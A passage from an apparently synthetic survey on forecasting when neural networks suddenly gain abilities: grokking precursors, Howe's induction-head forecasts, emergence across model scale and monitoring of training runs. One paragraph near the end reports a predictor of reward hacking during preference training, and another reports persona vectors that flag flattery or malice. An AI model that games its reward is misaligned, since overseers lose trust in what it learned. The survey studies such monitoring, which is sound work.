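The networks deviated about three times as far when the residual was high. But this measures distance, so a large deviation could mean either that the network returns slowly or that it is moving away from its old state. The two rows are also hard to reconcile with recovery in a smooth valley, where halving the disturbance should roughly halve the deviation, because the smaller disturbance caused a slightly larger deviation.

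The test used four runs at high residual and five at low residual. All had settings that lead to grokking, so the test cannot show whether networks that never generalise become equally sensitive. It also grouped the periods by residual, not by the time left before the jump, so it links sensitivity to rapid changes in the outputs but does not establish that sensitivity rises before the jump.

Curvature measurements do not show a valley flattening as the jump approaches either. Notsawo and colleagues computed the largest and smallest curvature of the loss surface along the network's path. The smallest was close to zero for most of the run and became negative during the spikes. Nearly flat directions were therefore present for most of the run, as expected under the slow-drift account of grokking. To detect an approaching jump, a researcher would need to find a direction whose curvature falls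 later.

Xu found a candidate in the attention weights. A weight matrix stretches its inputs by different factors, called singular values, along different directions. If the two largest are equal, no single direction is stretched the most, and a small disturbance can rotate the leading direction freely. In one addition run, the two values became nearly equal around step 1,700, the defect rose at step 2,000, one value was clearly larger by step 2,800, and the network generalised at step 3,100. The other grokking runs in modular arithmetic followed the same order.

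The order was different on the other tasks, SCAN and Dyck. Their largest singular values were already close together at the start, and Xu found that one came to dominate only after the network had generalised. The share of the weights' total movement that lies along a single direction began to fall before the jump on Dyck but was still rising after the jump on SCAN. A researcher who had studied only modular arithmetic could have mistaken either change for a general precursor.

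A direct test would apply the method of paired copies at regular intervals along the plateau, with the same size of disturbance each time, and record how long the gap between the copies takes to shrink. It would compare runs that generalise with runs that do not, all with the same settings, so that weight decay or the learning rate cannot explain the difference. Researchers would have to fix the alarm threshold in advance and give runs that have not jumped plenty of time, because one of the 12 control runs without weight decay in Xu's experiments unexpectedly grokked at step 41,700. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the false alarm rate is below 10 per cent, researchers would need at least 29 runs without a jump and no alarm in any of them.

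## Scored forecasts: the case of induction heads

Few of the signals in the previous section have produced a checkable forecast of when a jump would happen. Induction heads are a good case for trying this, because researchers know which part of the circuit the rest depends on. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) used that part to forecast when individual small language models would learn to copy repeated sequences.

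### From a signal to a forecast

Scoring a forecast requires a definition of the event that doesn't change afterwards. Howe first dated each event to when a run reached half of its maximum score. A late outlier raised one run's maximum and moved its date, so Howe switched to an absolute threshold that a run must pass in two successive evaluations. Lead times also depend on the definition, as in Xu's Dyck runs.

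The forecaster chooses an alarm threshold on one set of runs and applies it unchanged to another. A lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones, so two methods' lead times can be compared only at the same false alarm rate. Howe allows alarms in at most 5 per cent of the runs where the ability never appears, and requires at least five such runs in every set.

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, independently propose a similar standard for failures that occur while a language model is writing, such as getting stuck in a repetitive loop. They choose the threshold so that only a set share of healthy answers raises an alarm, then measure how many tokens the first alarm comes before the loop. With false alarms limited to 5 per cent of healthy answers, the typical first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop in two models, but after the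 loop had begun in a third model. They also show why a good classifier can be useless as a warning. A rule that flags every answer that reaches the length limit separates looping from healthy answers almost perfectly, but it raises the alarm only when the loop has filled the available space.

A forecast of a date needs an interval, and someone has to check how often such intervals contain the true date. A 90 per cent interval should contain it in about nine runs out of ten.

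Runs that failed to learn are a poor test of false alarms because they might have succeeded with more training. Howe therefore prevents the model from learning the ability, either by removing what the ability requires from the training data or by using an architecture that cannot support it.

The final test uses new runs, with the event, threshold and interval all fixed before the runs begin. The forecast should also beat a simple alternative. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) reports that beating one is hard when forecasting ordinary benchmark scores within a single run. Across its sources, none of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and a specialised learning-curve model did better than assuming the score would stay at its last value.

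Even an accurate alarm is wrong most of the time if jumps are rare. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 windows of training, and a jump follows 1 window in 50. The alarm goes off in 90 per cent of the windows before a jump and in 5 per cent of the others:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump follows | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No jump follows | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |

Only 180 of the 670 alarms, or about 27 per cent, are correct. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would raise this share to 65 per cent. If instead the alarm were unchanged and jumps were ten times rarer, the share would fall to 3.5 per cent.

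In the example, errors are counted per window, whereas Howe counts false alarms per run. If a monitor has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in each window and the windows are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 92 per cent of 50-window runs without a jump.

### What an induction head needs first

Olsson and colleagues describe a circuit in which an induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. In the "Mrs Dursley" example, the previous-token head attends from "Dursley" to "Mrs" and adds information about "Mrs" to the network's internal state at "Dursley". At the second "Mrs", the induction head attends to "Dursley" because that position contains information about "Mrs".

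Without the previous-token head, the induction head has nothing to match. The mechanism works for any pair of tokens, so researchers can test it on random sequences that appear twice, where knowledge of language doesn't help. One score measures how strongly a head attends to the previous token. Another, the prefix-matching score, measures how strongly it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence.

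Because the induction head depends on the previous-token head, the previous-token head is a plausible precursor, but this dependence doesn't show how much earlier the previous-token head forms. If the two formed together, the previous-token head would give no useful warning.

### Predicting the date from the training settings

Part of the timing is predictable before training begins. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size and the context size (the number of tokens in each training sequence). They fitted three straight segments to each curve of the prefix-matching score and took the first bend as the date of formation. For 35 models, the number of steps U before that bend followed

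U = e^13.26/(B^0.37 C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences per batch and C the context size. Doubling the batch size reduces the predicted number of steps by 23 per cent, and doubling the context size reduces it by 35 per cent. The number of weights made no measurable difference between 50 million and 7 billion.

They also trained six configurations with three seeds each. The formula can be compared with those results:

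| Batch size | Context size | Steps from the formula | Steps measured | Typical spread between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 16,000 | 20,300 | 15% |
| 16 | 256 | 6,800 | 6,700 | 16% |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,900 | 3,200 | 7% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,900 | 2,900 | 2% |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,350 | 970 | 5% |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 810 | 8% |

The formula predicts the right order of magnitude in every row, but in two rows it is off by a third or more, much more than the spread between seeds. When Aoyama and colleagues convert steps to tokens, the correlation between prediction and measurement is 0.986. Part of that correlation comes from the conversion itself, which multiplies both numbers by the tokens per step, and these vary about 4,000-fold between the models. In cross-validation, a stricter test, they fitted the formula to 28 models and predicted the steps for the other seven, with R² between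 0.77 and 0.93.

They also examined whether induction heads form at all. The answer depends on how often a token recurs in its context and how reliably the same token follows it the second time. In 60 small models, the boundary was roughly

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

If a repeated token appears at one position in ten, the same successor has to follow it about 37 per cent of the time for induction heads to form. If it appears at one position in a hundred, the figure is 89 per cent. A researcher could use this boundary to design training data on which induction heads will not form.

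The formula predicts the same learning time for every random seed, so a forecaster has to examine the network's internals to predict which of two runs with otherwise identical settings will learn earlier.

### Thirty runs that differed only in their seed

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language in which a fixed table gives the probability of each next token from the current one. Some passages recur in the same context at varying distances, so a network can't copy them by looking a fixed number of tokens back. Howe found in a trial run that an earlier design had allowed that shortcut.

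The event was a gain of at least 2 nats from repetition in random sequences, which the runs reached between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm went off when the largest previous-token score in the first layer reached 0.10. The rank correlation between alarm and event times was 0.977 (95 per cent interval 0.911 to 0.995), where 1 would mean that the runs learned in exactly the order of their alarms. The median lead time was 975 steps, about 15 per cent of the steps leading up to the event.

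For comparison, Howe used hindsight to choose the best threshold for the training loss. It ranked the runs equally well, but its median lead time was 50 steps, and in at least one run its warning came 25 steps too late. The loss threshold therefore detects the jump as it happens. Howe had planned to compare the methods by rank correlation alone, and reports that this was a mistake because it would have made them look equally good.

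Howe used a method called split conformal prediction to turn each alarm into an interval in which the event was expected to occur. The forecast for each run was its alarm time plus 975 steps. Howe measured the errors of this forecast in 15 runs and set the width of the intervals from the largest error, as the standard formula requires for a 90 per cent interval with 15 errors. The intervals were typically 300 steps wide and contained the event in all 15 remaining runs.

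Before training began, a forecaster who had seen only the other runs could have given a range of about 1,750 steps. The precursor narrows that range almost sixfold. It also comes later in runs that learn later, unlike an alarm at a fixed step.

The false alarm test used 15 blocked runs, ten with no repetition in their data and five with only one layer. None triggered an alarm. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form even without repetition, but its score in those ten runs never exceeded 0.061. In this language the next token depends only on the current one, so the token before it helps predict the next one only when passages repeat.

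### Two blind tests of the fixed offset

Howe then froze the whole rule. The alarm threshold stayed at 0.10, and the event had to come between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. Howe tested the rule on two configurations that had not been used to design it. One had wider networks and less repetition in the data. The other kept the original architecture but used a new table of token probabilities, which defined a different language.

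| | Wider network, less repetition | New language |
|---|---|---|
| Events inside the interval | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Rank correlation | 0.988 | 0.952 |
| Median lead time | 1,012 steps | 987.5 steps |
| False alarms in blocked runs | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

These are forecasts as the opening section defines them, because Howe committed to the rule before training the networks. But the new language had the same structure as the old one, and three blocked runs per configuration provide little evidence about false alarms.

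### When the precursor forms for another reason

The earlier blocked runs were an easy test of the alarm because a previous-token head would not have lowered the loss in them. Howe next designed a language where the next token also depends on one bit of information about the previous token, so a previous-token head lowers the loss even without repetition. As Howe had predicted, the original alarm went off in all 10 blocked runs on this language, between steps 650 and 4,400.

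The repaired alarm requires both a previous-token head and a small gain from repetition at the same evaluation. The gain alone raised temporary false alarms in 2 of 10 runs. The combination, which Howe had specified before the test, raised none in the 10 blocked runs. It also ranked the 10 learning runs perfectly, with a median lead time of 1,900 steps. However, zero false alarms in 10 runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 26 per cent.

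In this language, the previous-token head can form early because it is useful on its own, so the gain from repetition probably determines when the combined alarm goes off. In the first language, that early gain was almost unrelated to when the event occurred (rank correlation −0.03). The combined alarm's timing may therefore depend on different signals in different languages.

Across both languages, Howe counts no false alarms in 33 blocked runs if the combined alarm replaces the original in the harder language. Treating all 33 as one sample puts the true false-alarm rate below about 9 per cent. But the sample mixes very different kinds of blocked run, and in all of them the developer knew from the design that induction could not form. Every run in the main experiment that could learn did, so the experiment is stronger evidence about when a jump will come than about whether it will.

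### A fraction of the journey

In Howe's next experiment, halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and event 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Either change would have pushed most events far outside the old interval. The fixed offset had worked in the two blind tests because their changes left the overall speed of learning much the same.

Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm came at a median of 84.3% of the way to the event. The range was 82.5% to 86.5% for the middle half of the runs and 73.9% to 89.8% for all of them. An alarm at step 5,000 therefore suggests an event near step 5,900.

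Because this pattern came from existing data, Howe fixed a new rule and then tested it on new runs with a different learning rate. The rule required the event to occur between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm time. All five events fell within this range, at 1.16 to 1.23, and the blocked runs raised no false alarms.

The new interval is much wider than the old one. Its limits match the full range of the 80 earlier runs, so the five successes are not very surprising. For an alarm at step 5,500, the interval runs from about step 6,100 to step 7,500. That is a width of about 1,400 steps, and the jumps in the original 30 runs all fell within 1,750 steps of each other. At familiar settings, the interval therefore adds little to knowing when earlier runs jumped. It is more useful at new settings, where there are no earlier jumps to go by.

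The fraction could also stay roughly constant simply because a lower learning rate slows every stage of training equally. Any two milestones would then keep the same ratio, whether or not one depends on the other. Howe does not explain the value of 0.84. One hypothesis in the preprint is that other learnable patterns compete with induction for the gradient and delay it.

### Forecasts that failed on grokking

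Before turning to language models, Howe tried to forecast grokking in 466 existing runs on modular arithmetic and images of handwritten digits. In some runs, Howe had held the overall size of the weights fixed or added a training term that pulled the network's representations towards a chosen structure. These interventions changed the time to generalisation by up to a factor of 100. In Howe's companion paper *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026), pulling a network towards the correct structure for addition typically shortened this time, but only 22 of 30 runs generalised.

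Forecasting worked well when the training recipe stayed the same. An alarm that combined several measurements had a median lead time of 10,400 steps on new seeds, about 60 per cent of the delay, and raised no false alarms in networks that had learned the wrong structure. On another set of new runs, the median lead time was 18,000 steps.

The same approach failed when Howe tuned alarms on ordinary runs and tested them on runs with interventions that changed the training recipe. An alarm based on the size of the weights had a median lead time of zero, because the interventions held the weights at sizes where ordinary networks never generalise. The combined alarm also failed, because it used the size of the weights as context to keep its false alarm rate low, and the interventions altered that size. A simpler probe of the network's representations still gave lead times of 4,400 to 16,400 steps,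 but it was prone to false alarms in networks that resembled successful ones.

Howe partly fixed this by accepting the probe's alarm only while the size of the weights was in a range that allows generalisation. With this restriction, the median lead time was 12,400 steps and the alarm missed no events. Howe took the range from the companion papers rather than fitting it to the test data. But the 466 runs include interventions from those papers, so the range may not be fully independent of the test data.

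Thresholds also failed to transfer between arithmetic and digit tasks, in either direction. In one collection of arithmetic runs, no alarm met the 5 per cent limit on false alarms. Some blocked networks in that collection had built the complete internal structure but could not generalise, and they showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before their jump. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* shows the same danger, since its networks kept useful structure under heavy label noise.

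The most striking failure was a spectral probe that needed no labels. In validation it had a lead time of 34,200 steps, the longest of any method in the preprint. When Howe repeated the test on fresh runs, the probe raised false alarms in blocked networks. Individual runs showed that it had mostly detected whether Howe had intervened. Because the interventions also changed when networks generalised, the probe had seemed to predict generalisation.

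### How much weight the results can bear

The blind tests are unusually careful for this field, and Howe reports the failures in detail in the preprint. Four of these failures met criteria that Howe had set in advance for abandoning a claim. But Howe is the only author, and no one seems to have independently replicated the forecasts. The main experiments cover one ability in very small networks trained on artificial languages. Howe recorded the predictions in a public repository that Howe controls, not with an outside registry. The repository's public history makes later changes easier to detect, but it can't rule out unreported trials.

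Howe checked the order of events in models that others had trained. The table shows the last checkpoint before each ability appeared. The Pythia values are typical of five sets of checkpoints, from models with 70 to 410 million weights.

| Models | Tokens seen | Previous-token score | Gain from repetition, in nats | Ability present at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.07 billion | 0.37 | 0.022 | 2.1 billion |
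| OLMo | 8 billion | 0.43 | 0.71 | 12 billion |
| OLMo 2 | 1 billion | 0.22 | −0.14 | 21 billion |

In all three families, the previous-token head was in place before the induction heads. The checkpoints are too far apart to measure the lead time, and in OLMo 2 the induction heads could have formed anywhere within a span of 20 billion tokens. The Pythia results also test the formula from Aoyama and colleagues, which predicts formation after about 410 steps for Pythia's settings. At step 512 the induction score was only 0.019, so the heads formed at least a quarter later than predicted.

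*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026), an independent study, does not find the same order. It examined ten checkpoints from each of three models with about a billion active weights. Previous-token heads reached Xu's milestone at the same checkpoint as induction heads in two models, and well after them in the third. But the milestone was 30 previous-token heads, and a single one may be enough to support induction, so the study is only weak evidence against Howe's order.

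Xu also found that the heads responsible for induction change during training. Of all the heads that were in either the set present when the ability formed or the final set, only about a third were in both. A monitor that follows particular heads could therefore miss the ability later in training, while one that takes the highest score across all heads, as Howe's does, would be less affected. The ability itself can also weaken. In the smallest Pythia model that Howe examined, the induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 later in training.

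*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. Public models are therefore no longer limited to one run per configuration, which was Howe's reason for arguing that they can't test forecasts for individual seeds. The obstacle is instead that *PolyPythias* saved no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, when induction appears in the Pythia models Howe examined.

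*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* used these same runs to study a related skill, completing a repeated list of numbers. When the networks learned to do this varied widely between seeds, and some of the smaller ones never did. In the run examined in detail, previous-token and copying patterns appeared between the same two checkpoints, so the checkpoints don't show whether one came first. An accompanying article, *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), states that nobody can predict exactly when an ability will appear within a single run. Howe's results challenge that statement for induction heads in small networks. But completing the list correctly may take more than a working induction head, so a forecast of when the circuit forms won't necessarily predict when every skill that uses it will appear.

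A replication on natural text could reuse the initial weights and shuffled training data that van der Wal and colleagues published for their new seeds. Repeating the first 1,000 of the 143,000 steps, with a checkpoint every few steps after step 512, would take less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. The checkpoints would show whether the previous-token head forms early enough to forecast when induction heads will form in each seed.

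## Larger models: jumps across scale and what developers can monitor

The induction-head forecasts followed one network across training steps, but a developer planning a larger model wants to know whether it will have an ability that every existing model lacks. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They argued that extrapolating the performance of smaller models is not enough to predict such abilities.

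Warning signs based on fluctuations don't carry over to jumps across scale, because models of different sizes come from separate training runs. Reusing the seed doesn't link the runs. As Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) note in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, the initial weights that a seed produces at one size have no meaningful relation to those it produces at another. A curve of test scores against model size therefore plots separate results, usually one per size, and a sudden rise may come from luck or badly chosen training settings.

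Predictions across scale depend on how well each model's settings are tuned. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, used models with 4 to 34 million weights to predict the loss of a model with 268 million. They saw no regular relation between size and loss when they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, but with 256 they could predict the loss accurately. Small models were much more sensitive to the settings. At 4 million weights, 7.9 per cent of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. A series of carelessly tuned models could therefore show a jump only because the larger ones tolerate poor settings better.

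### How a metric can create a jump

Suppose that an answer has ten tokens and counts as right only if all ten are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, accuracy on the full answer is the accuracy per token raised to the tenth power:

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token, in nats | Average number of wrong tokens | Accuracy on the full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
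| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that reported jumps across scale generally arise in this way. They assume that the loss per token falls smoothly with the number of weights N, for example as

L = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The model then gets a single token right with probability exp(−L) and a k-token answer right with probability exp(−kL). If α is −0.5, the second model in the table is about 10 times as large as the first, and the third about 180 times. The loss follows the same power law throughout, but on a test of 100 questions the smallest model would score zero about nine times in ten.

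"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion weights, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models got larger, but the number of corrections needed to reach the right answer fell smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

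Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. More than 92 per cent of the jumps that earlier researchers had identified in it by hand appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model gives the correct option the highest probability. For a family of models called LaMDA, the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues scored the models' probabilities directly.

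These results show that a metric can produce a jump, but they are weaker evidence that all jumps arise this way. The 92 per cent figure depends partly on how often BIG-Bench uses the two metrics. The two largest GPT-3 models differ 26-fold in size, so an abrupt change could have occurred between those sizes.

Where the explanation holds, forecasters can extrapolate the per-token score from models that still fail the full task. But they need to know the right answer token by token, and a task such as programming has many right answers.

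### Jumps that survive a change of metric

A smoother metric also does not change the practical consequences. If a program works only when every line is right, its users experience the change from 0.1 to 60 per cent however smoothly the per-token score rises. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) make this point about policy decisions in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They also report that jumps remained on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, even when they measured the probability of the right answer.

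Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed published data and found that task scores closely followed a simple linear law in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. A forecaster who trusted the linear law would have been wrong in the other 61 per cent of cases, though not all of these were jumps, since some scores fell as models grew and others were irregular.

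Zhao and colleagues suggest that jumps are real but that where they occur is partly random. They trained small transformers of various sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of random seeds, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs formed two groups, one that generalised well and one that did not. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trains one network per size will usually get the most common result at each size, and so will see a jump.

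Suppose a network's chance of learning an ability is 20, 50 and 80 per cent at three increasing sizes, and a researcher trains one network at each size. The ability will first appear at the smallest size in 20 per cent of such experiments, at the middle size in 40 per cent and at the largest in 32 per cent. In the remaining 8 per cent it won't appear at all. The size at which the ability first appears in one such experiment is therefore not a property of the training recipe.

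The two groups persisted when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous score, the loss on the worst token of each answer, so a strict pass mark can't explain them. The Pythia models show a similar split on the repeated-list task, where only some of the smaller networks succeeded. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports that all ten seeds succeeded at both 160 and 410 million weights, and that larger models learned the task earlier on average.

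The evidence from larger language models is less direct. Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 models and retrained them 80 times for each mixture of data. When MMLU questions made up 10 per cent of the data, the runs of the model with half a billion weights again split into two groups. The lower group had failed to learn the multiple-choice format, and the upper group's scores started at 25 per cent, the score for guessing, so the split mainly reflected whether a run had learned how to answer. The model with 1.5 billion weights consistently scored around or above the level of guessing. For each mixture, the 80 runs also shared most of their initial weights.

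If results do form two groups, the spread between seeds could serve as a warning across scale, much as fluctuations do within a run. For a success rate p, the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail result is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.1 at p = 1 per cent, 0.3 at 10 per cent and 0.5 at 50 per cent. Measuring the spread takes many runs when success is rare. At a success rate of 1 per cent, a developer needs about 300 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one success. On the addition task, highly successful runs also appeared abruptly once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, so the spread would have given little warning below that size.

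As of 2026, neither side's original position explains all the evidence. Lourie and colleagues (2026) summarise the literature as showing that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but don't eliminate it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) notes that no theory yet predicts which tasks a model will master just by growing and which require a qualitative change in its internal structure.

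### Measuring rare successes

A model that fails every question on a test may still succeed once in 10,000 attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measure such rare successes in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, using a method called PassUntil. The model answers a question repeatedly until r answers have passed. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. The researchers set r to 1 or 2 and stop at a limit such as 100,000 attempts.

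This estimate, r/K, is too high on average when successes are rare, because a lucky early pass raises it sharply. If the true rate is 0.1 per cent, r/K averages about 0.7 per cent for r = 1 and 0.2 per cent for r = 2. Hu and colleagues compare predicted estimates with measured ones, so the bias affects both.

If the loss on the right answer follows a power law, the success rate is

exp(−cN^(−α))

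where N is again the number of weights and c and α are now positive constants. The logarithm of −log(success rate) then falls in a straight line against log N. Hu and colleagues fitted this law to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion weights and predicted the results of a model with 2.4 billion. They tried one fit for a whole test and separate fits for each question, using the loss where successes were too rare:

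| Task | Measured | Predicted, one fit per test | Predicted, one fit per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, first data mixture | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| Programming, second data mixture | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Understanding dates | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Naming films from emoji | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The 0.05 per cent error in the abstract is from the per-question fit in the first row. The same method's forecast in the last row is 19 per cent too high. The forecasts also extrapolate only a short way. The target model was 1.6 times as large as the largest model in the fit and took about 2.6 times the computation, because larger models also received more data.

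PassUntil doesn't yet work for multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide small improvements. Some other abilities don't follow the law. In five of eight tasks that involve unusual patterns in the prompt, success grew faster with model size than the law's straight line predicts. In the other three, the smallest models succeeded too rarely to tell whether it did.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several circuits for the same task and that the best one determines the result. Suppose one circuit succeeds with probability exp(−5N^(−0.2)) and another with probability exp(−50/N), where N is now the size relative to the smallest model. The first circuit succeeds 0.7 per cent of the time at N = 1 and 4.3 per cent at N = 10. Extrapolating from these figures gives 14 per cent at N = 100, but by then the second circuit succeeds 61 per cent of the time. The second circuit already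 succeeded 0.7 per cent of the time at N = 10, but the first circuit's better performance masked it. Someone who could measure the two separately might have noticed. Hu and colleagues tested the idea only loosely, by showing that a formula with two circuits fits the curves better.

### Bringing the jump forward by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues instead make small models acquire the ability early by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on examples of the task. A fine-tuned model rises above chance at a higher pretraining loss, and so at an earlier stage, than a model that gets only a few examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning on more examples makes the rise happen even earlier.

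They treat the test score as flat until the pretraining loss falls to a threshold E, after which the score rises in a straight line. With D fine-tuning examples, the threshold is

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are constants fitted to the data. To predict the threshold without fine-tuning, they set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt.

They fitted the formula to checkpoints of an OpenLLaMA model with 3 billion weights, which scored at or near chance without fine-tuning. Checkpoints of models with 7 and 13 billion weights provided the true thresholds. By leaving out the later 3-billion checkpoints, they worked out how early each forecast would have succeeded:

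| Task | Computation at the jump, relative to the earliest successful forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

A forecast counted as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of the true threshold. On APPS, a difficult programming test, the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion weights, solved 0.16 per cent of problems. Snell and colleagues forecast that the threshold lay about 0.15 nats beyond that model, which they converted to roughly 325 billion weights, with a 90 per cent interval from 250 to 500 billion. The allowed error of 0.1 nats is two-thirds of that 0.15-nat distance. They had no larger model trained on the same data, so they could not check the forecast.

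The larger models were known to improve on all four tasks in the table, so the experiment can't measure false alarms. To measure them, Howe trained networks in which the ability was blocked. The equivalent here would be tasks that even the 13-billion-parameter model never learns. A forecaster also needs training examples of the ability, often several hundred, so they must have thought of the ability beforehand. Snell and colleagues think the method may work less well for abilities that combine many skills, such as acting as an autonomous agent.

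The method also assumes that models with the same pretraining loss have the same abilities. Lourie and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption and cite evidence that it holds when the pretraining data stay the same. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites models with nearly identical loss that differ substantially in task performance. If runs with different seeds split into two groups near the threshold, a forecast based on loss could correctly predict how likely a model is to have the ability and still be wrong about the one model a developer trains.

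### Monitoring a run in progress

Developers have successfully forecast performance across much larger gaps in scale for abilities that their smaller models already had. According to Snell and colleagues, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's results from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. Hu and colleagues note that OpenAI did not disclose its method and acknowledged that it still could not predict certain abilities.

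Barez and colleagues propose a four-step procedure for use during training. The developer first chooses a quantity to monitor, either an ordinary test score or a progress measure, and fixes an acceptable range and a response in advance. The developer then measures the quantity at each checkpoint. If it leaves the range, the developer intervenes, for example by returning to an earlier checkpoint and changing the data, and then tests the model again. Barez and colleagues report that no published system carries out the whole procedure at scale.

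Researchers have demonstrated parts of this approach. Some use small models or early checkpoints to forecast which passages of training data a large model will memorise. Their priority is to avoid misses, because a miss means training a full model that leaks the passage, while a false alarm wastes only the small amount of compute used in a trial run. The same reasoning could justify a low alarm threshold for dangerous abilities, if checking an alarm takes few resources.

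Another group forecasts reward hacking while a model trains on human preferences. Their predictor uses the uncertainty of the reward estimates, how far the model has moved and the diversity of its outputs. In pairs where only one case involves reward hacking, it assigns that case the higher risk 82 per cent of the time. This figure does not measure how early the warning comes or the false alarm rate.

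The clearest use of internal signals is in fine-tuning. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as flattery or malice. During fine-tuning, movement along this direction correlates strongly with changes in the model's behaviour. Researchers can also compare the training data with the vector before fine-tuning and flag examples likely to produce the trait. This gives them advance warning, but only of traits that someone has already named.

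Barez and colleagues also cite two cases from pretraining in which internal changes come before gains in performance. Circuits for recalling facts form before a model acquires the facts, and attention patterns that follow sentence structure form before its grammar improves sharply. Using these changes as alarms would require the kind of blind test that Howe ran on small networks.

The fine-tuning results roughly indicate how often a developer would have to test. If a forecast becomes possible only when the computation is within a factor of 1.9 of the jump, as for CommonsenseQA, tests at every fourfold increase in computation could miss the warning period completely. Tests at every 1.5-fold increase would always include at least one within it. In the worst case, that test would come after 79 per cent of the computation leading up to the jump. The developer would need enough time in the remaining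 21 per cent to fine-tune the checkpoint, interpret the result and decide whether to stop.

### Why large runs are hard to monitor

Developers usually train a large model once per recipe, so they lack the repeated runs that Howe used to set forecast intervals and count false alarms. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* points out that most methods for predicting task scores need either models of several sizes or the scores of many existing models. Smaller runs can partly replace the missing repeated runs if their thresholds transfer to the large model. Howe's failures on grokking give reason to doubt that they do.

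Widely spaced checkpoints hide the order of events between them. Most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and the probability of a correct answer often jumps between two neighbouring ones. Storage limits alone don't explain the wide spacing. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 154 copies, as many as in a Pythia series, would need about 22 terabytes. A developer can also compute known measures during the run without saving the weights, so saved copies are needed mainly for measures that nobody has thought of yet.

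For most abilities, nobody knows which circuit to measure. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, researchers took the last Pythia checkpoint without an ability and gave up to 16 of its attention heads the attention patterns from the next checkpoint. This recovered most of the improvement, so much of what the ability required was already present in the earlier checkpoint. But they chose the heads by comparing the checkpoints before and after the jump, which is impossible before the jump happens.

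The total loss can't replace such knowledge because it averages over too many skills. In an artificial task from the same work, a transformer computed 16 outputs, each from a different set of three input bits. Its total loss fell in steps, and separate loss curves for each output showed that a step occurred when the model learned the rule for one output. A language model learns far more than 16 skills. If a new ability lowers the loss by 2 nats on one token in 10,000, the average falls by only 0.0002 nats. Separate loss curves for different kinds of text would make this change easier to see, but someone has to decide in advance which kinds to separate.

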